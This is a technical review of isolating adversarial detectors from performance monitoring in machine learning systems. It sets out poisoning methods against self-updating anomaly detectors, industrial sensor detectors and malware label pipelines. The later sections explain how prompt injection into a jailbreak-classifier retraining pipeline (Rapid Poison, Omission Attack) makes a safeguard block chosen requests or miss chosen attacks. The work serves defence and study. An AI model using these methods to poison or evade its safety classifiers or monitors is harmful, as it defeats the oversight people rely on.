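# Isolating Adversarial Detection Models from Performance Monitoring in Machine Learning Systems

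## What are adversarial detection and performance monitoring, and why do they share data?

Adversarial detection and performance monitoring are two ways of watching a machine learning system after it goes into use. Performance monitoring checks whether the system's predictions are right, how quickly it answers, and whether incoming data still looks like the data it learned from. Adversarial detection looks for people who are trying to make the system fail or misbehave. The two often share logs, labels and retraining jobs. Sharing saves work, but an attacker who can influence one may be able to corrupt the other. Isolating them means designing the system to make this harder.

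The *protected model* is the model that does the system's main job and that someone may attack. An *adversarial detector* is a model or rule that classifies an input, or a pattern of use, as an attack or not. The *performance monitor* consists of measurements and alarms that track whether the protected model is accurate, fast and running on the kind of data it learned from. In a bank, the protected model might score loan applications. The performance monitor would track how often the scores match later repayments, and the adversarial detector would flag applicants who submit hundreds of slightly altered forms to learn which ones pass.

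No single body of research covers separating adversarial detection from performance monitoring. The evidence comes from work on malware and intrusion detection, data drift, language model safeguards, IT operations and safety engineering. A result from one of these settings may not hold in another.

Existing classifications treat adversarial detection and performance monitoring as related kinds of monitoring. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) sort monitoring into six categories, which they acknowledge overlap. Performance monitoring falls mostly under functionality (whether the system still works as intended) and operations (whether the service is consistent), while attacks and misuse come under security. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*,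 Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and put adversarial behaviour under "safety", one of fifteen monitored properties, which also include feature drift and operational performance. Their catalogue of 60 monitoring tools includes both Llama Guard, which filters a language model's inputs and outputs, and TensorFlow Data Validation, which checks data pipelines for anomalies. The evidence for all these tools is limited. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine tested monitoring in live production.

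### Where the detector sits

In spam, malware and intrusion filtering, the model being protected is also the adversarial detector, so measuring its accuracy means measuring how well it detects attacks. These filters are attractive targets because they learn from material that attackers send. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes spam filter useless.

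For image classifiers and language models, the detector usually runs alongside the main model and scores the same inputs. It may be a much smaller model or a handful of rules, and it may never learn from live traffic. This difference matters because the evidence later in this report comes from both settings. A poisoned spam filter is a main model that learned from an attacker's data. Whether a detector alongside a language model can be poisoned the same way depends on what it learns from.

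### How many alarms are real

A detector typically gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score reaches a set *threshold*. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of attacks that it misses. Lowering the threshold reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms.

A hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its detector flags 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests. Each day, it catches 900 attacks, misses 100, and flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Only about 8% of its 10,890 daily alarms are for actual attacks.

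A better detection rate would hardly help, because even if the detector caught all 1,000 attacks at the same false-positive rate, only about 9% of its alarms would be real. Staff currently see around eleven false alarms for each true one, and because attacks are so rare, that ratio depends mostly on the false-positive rate. The 989,110 requests that raise no alarm include the 100 missed attacks, roughly one in 10,000, so an engineer who treats unflagged traffic as clean is slightly wrong every day. Overall accuracy is a poor warning sign, since 1,000 wrong answers in a million change it by only a tenth of a percentage point.

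### One request through the system

The monitor and the detector have a use for the same resources at every stage of this service's operation. When a customer's request arrives, a gateway checks the caller's credentials and passes the request to the model, which looks up facts about the customer in a feature store (a database of precomputed model inputs) and returns a prediction. The service logs a copy of the request and the prediction. Days or weeks later, someone finds out the right answer, which is stored as a label. A retraining job fits a new version of the model to the accumulated data, and a dashboard shows staff how the system is doing.

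| Stop | What both use | Use in performance monitoring | Use in adversarial detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Time, account and size of each request | Traffic, delay and error counts | Patterns of use, such as one account sending thousands of near-copies |
| Model | Predictions and confidence scores | Shifts in output, as a stand-in for accuracy | Scores based on how the model responds to an input |
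| Logs | Stored requests and responses | Drift tests | Attack scoring and later investigation |
| Feature store | Computed input values | Comparison with training data | Inputs to the detector |
| Labels | Verdicts from users, analysts or later events | Accuracy | Training examples and error rates |
| Retraining | The job that fits new versions | Keeping the protected model current | Refitting the detector or resetting its threshold |
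| Dashboard | Alarms and summary figures | Deciding when to repair or retrain | Deciding what to block or investigate |

Logging is the clearest example of how adversarial detection and performance monitoring come to share data. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020) describes a design in which customers get their answers at normal speed while a logger sends a copy of each request and response to a message broker, a program that distributes events to other programs. The broker passes the copies on to modules that check for outliers, drift and attacks. The paper calls this a "clean separation of concerns" between the model and the analysis, and it is one in the sense that a slow detector can't hold up the model. But the analysis modules all read the same log, so anyone who can alter or flood it changes the input to all of them at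 once.

*Telemetry* is the logs, metrics and request traces that a running system records about itself. A *telemetry stream* is one path by which a system collects, carries and stores telemetry. Two streams are *independent* to the extent that an attacker who alters one cannot alter the other, so independence depends on the attacker. Two streams may be independent against a customer who can only send requests, but not against an intruder who has an administrator's password.

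Labels are a weak point because they are scarce. Rao and colleagues report that correct answers for live data often come late, cost a lot or never arrive. Without enough labels, engineers rely on statistics of the inputs and predictions, which an attacker can influence just by sending requests. An attacker may also be able to submit labels. The platform that Klaise and colleagues describe computes accuracy from labels sent to a dedicated feedback endpoint, and if customers supply those labels, an attacker with a customer account can too.

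A request to a language-model application passes through more stages, which gives adversarial detection and performance monitoring more places to share data. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace a request through eight stages: the user's prompt, a query for available tools, a combined prompt to the model, a plan from the model, the tool calls, a final prompt, the final response and its delivery. The model may also consult document stores and its own memory. Their table of fourteen threats includes model drift, which a performance monitor would normally track, and "live data poisoning", which covers manipulated feedback, poisoned content and tampered telemetry. To detect disguised inputs, Zhang and colleagues recommend gathering signs from spelling, meaning and images into one telemetry stream. This makes sense for attacks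 that show up only when several weak signs appear together, but it also gives someone who can tamper with telemetry a single place to do it.

### A toolkit that shares by default

Common tools already combine the two pipelines, so a team can merge them without deciding to. Alibi Detect is a Python library from Seldon, the company where Klaise and colleagues worked. Seldon's *Overview* describes the library's focus as outlier, adversarial and drift detection. An outlier is a single input unlike the training data, and drift is a change in the data as a whole. KServe is a popular platform for serving models, and its *Deploy InferenceService with Alibi Outlier/Drift Detector* shows how to connect its request log to the library's outlier and drift detectors. Seldon also sells the library as a module that reports all three kinds of finding to one observability system, where they can lead to alerts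 or retraining.

The sharing can go as deep as the score itself. Seldon's *Adversarial AE detection and correction on CIFAR-10* builds a detector for a classifier *M* that sorts small pictures into ten classes. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture *x* and builds a new version *x′* from the compressed form. Training adjusts the autoencoder until *M* gives nearly the same class probabilities for *x′* as for *x*, whatever *x′* looks like. The adversarial score is then

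S(x) = KL divergence between M(x) and M(x′),

a measure of how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. An ordinary picture gets a low score. An attacked picture contains a small, carefully made disturbance that rarely survives the rebuilding, so the classifier's answer changes and the score jumps.

The classifier in this example starts at 93.15% accuracy. Two standard attacks reduce its accuracy to nearly zero, and classifying the rebuilt pictures instead restores it to well over 80%. Those attacks targeted only the classifier, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker who also knows about the detector. The example sets the threshold so that 95% of a batch of ordinary pictures fall below it, which gives a false-positive rate of about 5%. At the hypothetical service above, that would be 49,950 false alarms a day.

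This detector depends on the model it protects because it uses the classifier's predictions to compute its score, so a new version of the classifier also changes the detector. The score can also be used to monitor performance. Seldon points out that the method can detect common kinds of data corruption that hurt performance, and according to Alibi Detect's documentation, the adversarial detector can be turned into a detector for harmful drift. Klaise and colleagues report that drift tests on such a score effectively reveal malicious changes in the data. But a rise in the score could come from an attack or a dirty camera lens, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

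Operators can of course run the same library twice, on separate data and separate machines. It is just more work.

### Why the two jobs conflict

Data often change without any attack. Shoppers behave differently in December, and a new phone camera produces different pictures. *Concept drift* is change over time in the data, or in the relation between data and correct answers, that makes a trained model out of date. A good performance monitor has to adapt to it. If the comparison data stayed fixed, the drift alarm would eventually go off every day and people would ignore it. Seldon's *alibi_detect.cd.base*, a reference page for the library's drift detectors, describes an option for this (off by default) that replaces the comparison data with the last *n* inputs received or with a running random sample.

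The same option would be dangerous in an adversarial detector, which has to keep flagging an attack however often it is repeated. Under this rule, any input that arrives often enough becomes normal, so an attacker can shift the learned baseline by deliberately repeating an input.

*Adversarial drift* is concept drift that an attacker causes to defeat the deployed model. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) distinguish it from natural drift in three ways: only the malicious inputs change, the change depends on the deployed classifier because the attacker studies it first, and the change is always intended to make that classifier perform worse. In one method they describe, the attacker submits test inputs, notes which ones the classifier accepts as legitimate, then blends and perturbs those to produce a large batch of new attacks. They argue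 that most methods for handling drift assume that change is benign and that updating the model will fix it.

The three marks are clearly defined but hard to check in a live system. To confirm that only malicious inputs have changed, an engineer must already know which inputs are malicious, and the detector has just become bad at identifying them.

The conflict enters the running system through two feedback loops. In the *baseline loop*, incoming traffic updates the record of what is normal, and that record determines which traffic raises an alarm next. At the hypothetical service, this loop takes in 100 attacks a day that the current detector missed. In the *alarm loop*, people review and label the inputs that raised alarms, and those labels train the next detector, which raises the next alarms. The 100 missed attacks raise no alarms, so they never enter this loop as examples of attacks.

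The loops also separate two kinds of attack. *Evasion* means changing an attack so that an already trained detector misses it. *Feedback poisoning* means corrupting a detector by planting data that it will later learn from, or that engineers will use to calibrate it. Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) gives a malicious document designed to get past antivirus software as an example of evasion, and distinguishes this from feeding adversarial data into a classifier's training. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* uses the older terms "exploratory" for exploiting a finished classifier and "causative" for manipulating its training data. NIST's taxonomy also lists evasion and poisoning as different attacks.

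Evasion works even on a detector that never changes, so protecting the training data does not directly prevent it. Feedback poisoning requires a system that updates on data an attacker can influence. An attacker can combine the two. An input that evades the detector joins the unflagged traffic, and if that traffic is used to update the baseline, the input helps define what later counts as normal.

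### Five kinds of separation

"Separate" can mean several things here, and each closes off a different route.

- *Telemetry separation* concerns what each pipeline observes. The detector gets at least one telemetry stream that an attacker can't alter by altering the monitor's.
- *Model separation* concerns features and internal representations. The detector doesn't rely on the protected model's own view of an input.
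- *Update separation* concerns what each pipeline learns from. The detector might take its thresholds from a *trusted reference set*, a stored, access-controlled collection of examples for setting thresholds and testing updates. New data or a retrained detector might also have to pass an *update gate*, a series of checks before anything goes into use.
- *Infrastructure separation* concerns machines, accounts and keys, so that breaking into one pipeline doesn't open the other.
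- *Output separation* concerns who sees the alarms and who optimises them. A team whose targets reward a quiet dashboard has a reason to raise the detector's threshold, especially with eleven false alarms for every real one.

A system can have some of these kinds of separation without the others. The design that Klaise and colleagues describe runs its analysis modules as separate services, which is a step towards infrastructure separation, but feeds them from one log. Seldon's picture detector has update separation if its operator keeps it frozen after training and sets its threshold on a protected set of pictures, but it still depends on the classifier's predictions for every score. Conversely, a detector with its own model and features can learn from the same customer feedback as the rest of the system, in which case anyone who poisons that feedback also affects the detector.

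## How can an attacker shift a detector that learns from ordinary traffic?

An attacker can poison a detector that updates itself on incoming traffic by sending inputs that it accepts as normal, each chosen to move the baseline slightly towards the attack they plan to make later. They don't have to break in or edit stored records.

How far an attacker can shift the detector depends on how it learns. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) works this out mathematically for one simple design.

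### A detector with a moving centre

This detector represents each input, such as a web request, as a point. It flags any new point farther than a radius *r* from the centre *c*, which is the average of the points it has learned from. Only points within the radius count as normal and update the centre. The radius stays fixed because operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and because attackers could also poison a radius that adjusted itself. Engineers have used detectors of this kind for network intrusions, wireless sensors and jet engine vibration.

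The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular attack that currently lies outside the radius, so they need to drag the centre towards it. How quickly they can do this depends on how the detector makes room for new points. If it starts with *n* points and never discards any, the *i*-th new point *x* changes the centre like this:

new c = c + (x − c)/(n + i)

Each point counts for less than the one before, so after a while the detector hardly adapts at all. To keep up with drift, it can hold *n* fixed and discard one old point for each new one:

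new c = c + (x − x_old)/n

Kloft and Laskov consider discarding the oldest point, a random point, the point nearest to *x*, or an average point, which means putting *c* in place of *x_old*:

new c = c + (x − c)/n

This last rule is the easiest to analyse, and on average the random rule behaves the same way.

### If the attacker supplies all the traffic

The detector learns only from points inside the radius, so an attacker's most useful point lies at the edge, in the direction of the planned attack. At the edge, *x − c* has length *r*, so the point moves the centre by *r/n*. The edge moves with the centre, so the attacker can place the next point slightly farther out and move the centre by another *r/n*. After *i* points, the centre has moved by *i·r/n*. With *n* = 1,000, moving it by 3*r* takes 3,000 points.

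A detector that never discards anything is much harder to move. Its shift is at most *r*·ln(1 + *i/n*), so moving it by the same 3*r* would take at least 19,000 points, but it loses most of its ability to follow real changes in the data. Discarding the nearest point instead of an average one keeps the stored points varied, but in simulations the attacker still made steady progress. With high-dimensional data, the centre moved even faster than under the average rule.

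### If other people's traffic pulls the centre back

An attacker rarely supplies everything. Suppose they supply a fraction *v* of the points, and let *D* be the current shift measured in radii. With probability *v*, the next point is the attacker's and moves the centre outwards by 1/*n*. With probability 1 − *v*, it is an ordinary point. Ordinary points lie around the original centre, so on average each one pulls the centre back by *D/n*. The expected change per point is therefore

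(v − (1 − v)·D)/n

This is positive at first, but it shrinks as *D* grows and reaches zero at *D* = *v*/(1 − *v*). The expected shift levels off at *r·v*/(1 − *v*), however long the attack continues.

| Attacker's share of the points | Expected shift levels off at | Total points to get halfway there, with n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05r | about 730 |
| 30% | 0.43r | about 990 |
| 50% | r | about 1,390 |
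| 75% | 3r | about 2,770 |

The attacker's share of the learning data therefore matters more than how long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 5% of the points gets most of the shift possible at that share within a few thousand points, and continuing at the same share for another year adds almost nothing. To reach 3*r*, they would need to supply at least three quarters of the data.

In the hypothetical service from the previous section, attacks make up 0.1% of requests, which would shift a shared baseline by about a thousandth of *r*. But many services keep a separate baseline for each account. An attacker supplies all the traffic on their own account, so the first calculation applies there, and no other traffic pulls the centre back.

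The result assumes that the detector starts from clean data, that the attacker always knows where the centre is, and that the average of ordinary traffic stays the same. It also assumes that the detector keeps accepting every ordinary point after the centre has moved. This last assumption is weakest when the shift is large, because some ordinary points then fall outside the radius and stop pulling the centre back, so the bottom two rows of the table probably understate what an attacker could do.

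Kloft and Laskov deal with this by adding a guard. If the detector starts rejecting more than a fraction α of ordinary points, it returns to a safe earlier state. With the guard, and assuming that ordinary points spread evenly on both sides of the centre, the limit becomes

r·(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

For an attacker with 5% of the points and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058*r*, compared with 0.053*r* in the simpler model. The guard depends on the false-positive rate, which a performance monitor might track anyway, so completely separating the detector from the monitor could remove a useful defence. The guard also requires traffic that engineers know to be harmless, which in the experiments was a held-out set of normal requests.

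### How close real attacks are

Real attacks may need a much smaller shift than the 3*r* used as an example. Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a German research institute and compared a sample of them with 20 real exploits. The exploits lay only 0.06*r* to 0.18*r* outside the boundary. According to the formula, an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15% of the traffic to get them accepted.

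Simulated attacks came close to these predictions. For the most distant exploit, the predicted share was 15.2%, and the attack worked at 16% but failed at 14%. For the nearest, the predicted share was 5.5%, and the attack worked at 6% but failed at 4.5%. The attack was much easier for an attacker who supplied all the traffic. Against a detector that stored 250 requests and discarded the nearest one each time, that attacker needed to replace only 2% to 35% of the stored requests, or roughly 5 to 90.

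Generating 15% of a popular website's traffic would be expensive and easy to notice, but on a quiet internal service, an attacker might reach that share with a few hundred requests.

### Retraining on false sensor readings

A neural network has no single centre to shift, and no equally simple formula describes how far an attacker can move it, so the evidence comes from experiments. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) poisoned detectors for the computers that run plants such as waterworks.

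The detector is an autoencoder trained to reproduce normal sequences of sensor readings. It raises an alarm when its error stays above a threshold for a whole time window. Because industrial plants change over time, engineers regularly retrain it on new readings that raised no alarm. The attacker controls one sensor and wants to report, for example, a low water level in a full tank, so that the plant keeps pumping until the tank overflows. The original detector would catch such a sudden false reading, so the attacker first sends milder false readings and waits for the detector to be retrained on them.

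The plant's controller and the detector receive the same false reading. A second sensor next to the first helps with faults, but less with attacks, because an attacker who can reach one can often reach both.

Kravchik and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the false readings. The first, interpolation, moves from a normal signal towards the planned attack in steps, which get smaller whenever the detector would raise an alarm. The second, back-gradient optimisation, runs the training calculation in reverse to estimate how each change to a poisoned sample would affect the retrained detector's error on the planned attack. Both assume the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. The poisoning succeeded only if the retrained detector missed the planned attack and raised no false alarms on normal data.

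Tests on recordings from a small water treatment plant in Singapore paired seven attacks with four versions of the detector, which read sequences of different lengths. Interpolation succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations, with between 1 and 39 poisoned samples, and back-gradient optimisation succeeded in 20. On artificial signals, back-gradient optimisation usually achieved larger attacks with fewer samples than interpolation. Many attacks on artificial signals needed several times more poisoned data than the detector's original training set contained, which would be hard to deliver unnoticed.

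The detector's settings greatly affected how well the attacks worked. Most of the plant tests used a threshold of 0.2, although a threshold as low as 0.05 produced no false alarms on the same recordings. Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 made several attacks fail or require more samples. Longer sequences also made the attacks harder, but slightly reduced detection quality.

The researchers also ran two detectors together, one using short sequences and the other long ones, and counted an alarm from either as a detection. On artificial signals, one attack took 8 poisoned samples against the first detector alone, 5 against the second alone, and 62 against the pair. This is some evidence that model separation helps even when both detectors learn from the same poisoned data, but it comes from a single small test.

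All these experiments used recorded or artificial data. In a working plant, the controller responds to false readings and changes the process that the other sensors measure. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, extended the work to a simulated chemical plant that responds in this way. They describe the plant's response as an added difficulty for the attacker, because it can make the poisoning easier to notice and less effective.

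### Poisoning the labels

Many malware detectors learn from labelled files, unlike the detectors above, which classify inputs as normal or not without outside labels. The labels often come from antivirus programs. Researchers and companies commonly use VirusTotal, a website that scans each uploaded file with more than 70 antivirus engines. Anyone can upload a file, and paying customers can download files and their results to build training sets.

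Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented Bi-Iocane, an attack on this supply chain, in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*. It exploits the fact that antivirus engines often look for specific patterns, while a machine learning detector typically judges a file by its overall features. A tiny change can therefore reverse the antivirus verdict and leave the file looking almost the same to the detector. A detector trained on that file learns the wrong answer for everything that closely resembles it.

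The attack can train a detector to classify a piece of malware as harmless, or a harmless program as malware. The attacker needs to see the antivirus verdicts but doesn't need to know anything about the detector.

Yang and colleagues tested it on 241,070 Windows programs, about half of them malicious, with 13 antivirus engines and eight machine learning detectors. Their changes turned a malicious verdict into a harmless one in 91% of attempts. The reverse worked on ten of the 13 engines, where it succeeded 86% of the time on average.

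They then chose 60 target files, half malware and half harmless, and added altered copies of each to the training data with the false labels. An attack succeeded if the retrained detector misclassified the original, unaltered file. With labels from Microsoft Defender alone, the success rate rose from 65% with five copies per target to 98% with 100. Under a stricter rule, which counted a file as harmless only if all 13 engines agreed, the success rate rose from 56% to 92%.

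The paper emphasises that each target required only 0.06% of the training data, but the poison for all 60 targets came to 3.7%. Even that total is well below the shares that Kloft and Laskov found necessary for most exploits, probably because their detector has one centre, which all traffic helps to hold in place. With a more flexible model, the classification of one small group of similar files can change. A hundred mislabelled copies can easily outnumber the correctly labelled files that resemble the target, so the attacker needs a large share only of the data most similar to the target.

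Poisoning barely changes the detector's overall accuracy. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged files that are malware with the share of malware that the detector flags. Clean detectors averaged 97.43%, and the average for poisoned detectors never fell below 97.28%. Someone watching that score on a dashboard would have no reason to investigate.

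They also tried six existing defences against poisoned training data:

| Defence | What it does | Attack success, Microsoft Defender labels | Attack success, 13-engine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.9% | 92.1% |
| Spectral Signature | Removes files whose internal representation stands out in one direction | 93.1% | 86.7% |
| Sphere/Slab Filtering | Removes files far from the centre of their class | 90.4% | 86.2% |
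| Beatrix | Removes files that cause unusual correlations inside the model | 88.8% | 83.1% |
| Loss-Based Filtering | Removes files with abnormal training errors | 88.5% | 82.1% |
| SCAn | Looks for a class that is really a mixture of two groups | 92.5% | 84.3% |
| DPA | Trains five models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote | 88.9% | 86.4% |

These are the paper's own averages, which differ by up to two percentage points from the averages of its results for individual detectors. Either way, none of the defences stopped the attack. Each of the five filters removed the 5% of files it ranked most suspicious in every class, which would have removed all the poison if the rankings had been correct. The filters mostly look for files that stand out, but the poisoned files resemble ordinary ones.

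The results for VirusTotal itself are less conclusive. They suggest that harmless software could get a malicious label, but don't show that malware could get a harmless one. Yang and colleagues uploaded 30 altered harmless programs and 30 altered malware files. The number of engines that flagged the harmless programs rose from 0 to 26 on average, and dataset builders commonly treat about ten as enough to label a file malicious. For the malware, the number fell from 52 to 29, which is still far too many for a harmless label.

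The researchers themselves also put the poisoned files into the training sets. They did not test whether a careful developer would reject a hundred near-copies of the same program or notice the problem by scanning the files again later.

### Detectors that label their own data

Because correct labels are scarce, some detectors produce their own. They classify new files, treat their most confident answers as correct, and retrain on them. Even without an attacker, if the detector is confidently wrong about a file, retraining makes it more confident in that mistake, an effect known as self-poisoning.

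*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes a method designed to reduce this problem. Each month, the detector labels new files using separate confidence thresholds for malware and harmless software, and these thresholds adjust as the data drift. In one test on Android apps, the detector needed at least 96% confidence to label an app harmless but only about 63% to 70% to label it malware. The reasoning is that malware authors try to make their software look harmless, while the makers of harmless apps have no reason to imitate malware.

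The method improved most of the detectors tested, but retraining on correct labels usually worked better where drift was severe. On Drebin, the harder of the two Android datasets, one detector had an F1 score of 44.9% without updates, 57.1% with self-labelling and 68.3% when it retrained on correct labels. With self-labelling, it still missed 57% of the malware. Other self-labelling methods sometimes failed badly. On a dataset of Windows programs, one ended up flagging 92% of harmless files.

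A small amount of human labelling can make a large difference. In a separate Drebin test, analysts labelled the 50 apps with the least certain predictions each month, and the detector's F1 score reached 81.3%. Adding self-labelling raised the score only to 81.7%.

None of these tests included an attacker trying to poison the detector. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that someone could plant files that make the detector reinforce its own mistakes, and they call defence against targeted poisoning an open challenge. Self-labelling may tolerate random errors, but the errors an attacker causes aren't random. When the detector confidently labels a piece of malware harmless, the malware evades detection and also becomes a training example with that label.

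### Documented cases

There is little public evidence of real attempts. The clearest first-hand account is Bursztein's description of Google's experience with Gmail. Some of the most advanced spam groups reported huge numbers of their own spam emails as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn from the reports. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but doesn't say whether any of them worked.

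Attackers also use feedback against legitimate content. Bursztein gives the example of a group of 4chan users who left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to push down the CNN app in app stores. They targeted a ranking rather than an attack detector, but the same tactic could make a filter block legitimate messages. Nelson and colleagues demonstrated this in the laboratory in 2008, when they poisoned a spam filter so that it kept victims from receiving particular emails.

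The other well-known case involves VirusTotal. A short record in AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, credits McAfee's threat research team. Researchers examining a set of ransomware samples noticed that they all had the same compile time. They found that someone had used a code-rewriting tool to turn one original file into many variants. Some variants didn't run but still received the same ransomware label.

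Another version of the record, *added VirusTotal case-study*, states that the samples "poisoned the dataset" that machine learning models use to recognise this ransomware. This suggests that misleading files can enter a shared source of labels, but it doesn't establish that any detector became worse as a result, or that the uploader intended this.

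## What goes wrong when a detector is retrained on the attacks it catches?

Retraining a detector only on confirmed attacks lets attackers write part of its training set, although it avoids the risk, present with ordinary traffic, of treating unflagged inputs as normal. In tests on a language model safeguard, researchers used this to make a detector block harmless requests they chose and miss attacks that contained a concept they chose.

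### How Rapid Response works

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a language model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Many services put an adversarial detector in front of the model to catch jailbreaks, but attackers keep finding new ones that get past it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) pointed out that people had publicly broken even the best defences within hours of release. They proposed accepting that some attacks will succeed and focusing on quickly blocking similar ones.

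Their strongest version of the method has four steps:

1. Someone finds a jailbreak that got past the detector, for example by checking the model's answers afterwards.
2. A second language model, called the *variant writer* here, summarises how the jailbreak works and writes new prompts that use the same trick to ask for other harmful things.
3. Engineers fine-tune the detector (train it a little further) on these variants, with the label "attack", and on an equal number of harmless requests.
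4. They reset the threshold so that the system refuses the same share of requests as before.

Peng and colleagues tested this kind of retraining on six jailbreak strategies and three language models, with Llama Guard 2 as the detector and up to 1,000 variants per strategy. After retraining based on one example of each strategy, the detector cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions it had not been trained on by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

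Training the detector on 1,000 variants per strategy, rather than only the original examples, cut the attack success rate from about 12% to about 1.3% across both kinds of test. The models in these 2024 tests are now several generations old, but the method is still influential.

### Why providers want to adapt quickly

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains the appeal of retraining a detector on the attacks it catches. The company was mainly worried about someone using its models to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It expected this to take dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that stops working after a day or two is much less useful. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks for these topics to be available no more than one day in every five to ten.

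The argument depends on the kind of harm. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a fast repair may come too late if a single answer can do serious damage.

Anthropic tested variant training on about 16,000 prompts from people it had asked to attack an earlier system. It split the prompts by date, trained on variants of the earlier half and tested on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days.

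In the same test, the false-positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5% without any attacker causing it, probably because the detector had started to block more biology in general. Anthropic thought training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would fix this. But an attacker who wanted to cause such a rise could choose a subject that nobody was checking.

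### How a planted attack reaches the training set

Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew about their method might find ways to exploit it. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Rapid Poison*. Their attacker can submit jailbreaks but can't change the harmless training data or any label. Each submission must also be a genuine harmful request, or the defender will discard it.

The variant writer is the weak point because it is a language model that processes text from attackers. This exposes it to *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in a text make a model do something other than its assigned task. A planted submission works as an ordinary jailbreak when the defender checks it, but when the variant writer processes it, the hidden instructions can make the writer produce text the attacker has chosen, including harmless text. The pipeline labels everything the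 variant writer produces as "attack", so the attacker can get wrongly labelled examples into the training set without changing any labels directly.

Checking that each submission is a real attack doesn't stop poisoning. An automated judge rated 97% of poisoned submissions and 90% of clean ones as harmful, and rated 88% of poisoned submissions and 89% of clean ones as pursuing the intended harmful goal.

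For the main experiments, Huang and colleagues used Llama Guard 4 as the detector and several of Google's Gemini models to write the variants. The training set had 6,000 examples. Half were harmless requests from real chatbot users, and half were variants of 900 jailbreaks, 18 of which the attacker had planted. Each jailbreak had 3.33 variants on average, so the planted ones accounted for about 60 examples, or 1% of the training set. That is an upper bound because the injection sometimes fails.

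Amplification could be much greater when the defender has fewer examples to work from. Huang and colleagues write that one submission can expand into hundreds of poisoned examples, although in their experiments it expanded into three or four. The larger number better fits the original method, in which Peng and colleagues wrote 1,000 variants from a single example of each strategy, for a training set of roughly 12,000. If an attacker had planted one of those examples and the injection had worked every time, that submission would have supplied about 8% of the training data. Neither paper tested this, but it is a realistic worry because the first person to submit a new kind of jailbreak may well be its inventor.

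### How the label "attack" can teach the wrong lesson

A detector learns whatever features best separate the two labels in its training data, even if they have nothing to do with attacks. Suppose that 60 of the 6,000 examples are harmless questions that mention a certain company but are labeled "attack", and that no example labeled "harmless" mentions it. The company's name then perfectly predicts the label "attack". A detector that ignores the name will get most of those 60 examples wrong, so training pushes it to use the name.

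More harmless data can weaken the association. If the defender added 600 examples that mentioned the company and were labeled harmless, only 60 of the 660 examples with the name, or 9%, would be labeled as attacks. But the defender would have to guess which name, subject or format needed the extra examples. Adding harmless data of every kind may not be practical either. Huang and colleagues estimate that it would have to outweigh the rest of the training set by orders of magnitude, which could slow adaptation.

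Causing missed attacks is harder, because the attacker wants the detector to associate some feature with harmlessness but can only add examples labeled "attack". Huang and colleagues solved this with their Omission Attack. The attacker picks a concept, takes harmless requests that contain it, removes the concept, and gets the edited requests into the training set as attacks. The training set then has similar requests under both labels, but the concept appears only in the harmless ones, so the detector learns to treat it as a sign of safety. The attacker can later add the concept to a harmful request to help it evade detection.

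This explanation is the researchers' hypothesis, and the strength of the effect surprised them. In one experiment, at most three of the harmless training conversations mentioned the chosen concept. They suggest that the detector also relies on associations it learned in its original training, before it was poisoned.

The internal representations of one poisoned detector support part of this account. In the detector's later layers, adding the concept to harmful requests moved their representation towards that of harmless requests, while adding random text of the same length did not. The poisoning had therefore changed more than the final step that turns a representation into a verdict.

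### False alarms on chosen requests

The false-alarm attacks were often almost completely effective. Poisoned examples make up about 1% of the training set in every row of the table except the last, where they make up 5%.

| Harmless requests that the attacker targeted | False-positive rate after poisoning | Without poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in a chosen format (five formats tested) | 91% to 100% | about 0% |
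| Professional law | 98% | near 0% |
| Econometrics | 96% | near 0% |
| International law | 75% | near 0% |
| Machine learning | 73% | near 0% |
| High school biology | 47% | near 0% |
| General requests, across four datasets | 39% to 50% | 0.8% to 3.2% |

The five subject attacks caused false positives mainly on the subjects they targeted, where the rate averaged 77.8%, compared with 4.7% on other subjects. The econometrics attack was an exception and also caused false positives on related quantitative subjects. The format attacks used questions from one exam collection but worked nearly as well on questions from another, so the detector had learned to react to the format itself.

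The results for general requests are less clear. Huang and colleagues also report a rate of up to 88% with only 1% poisoning, which is hard to reconcile with 39% to 50% at 5% poisoning. They developed a better way of choosing examples when little of the data is poisoned, which may explain the difference.

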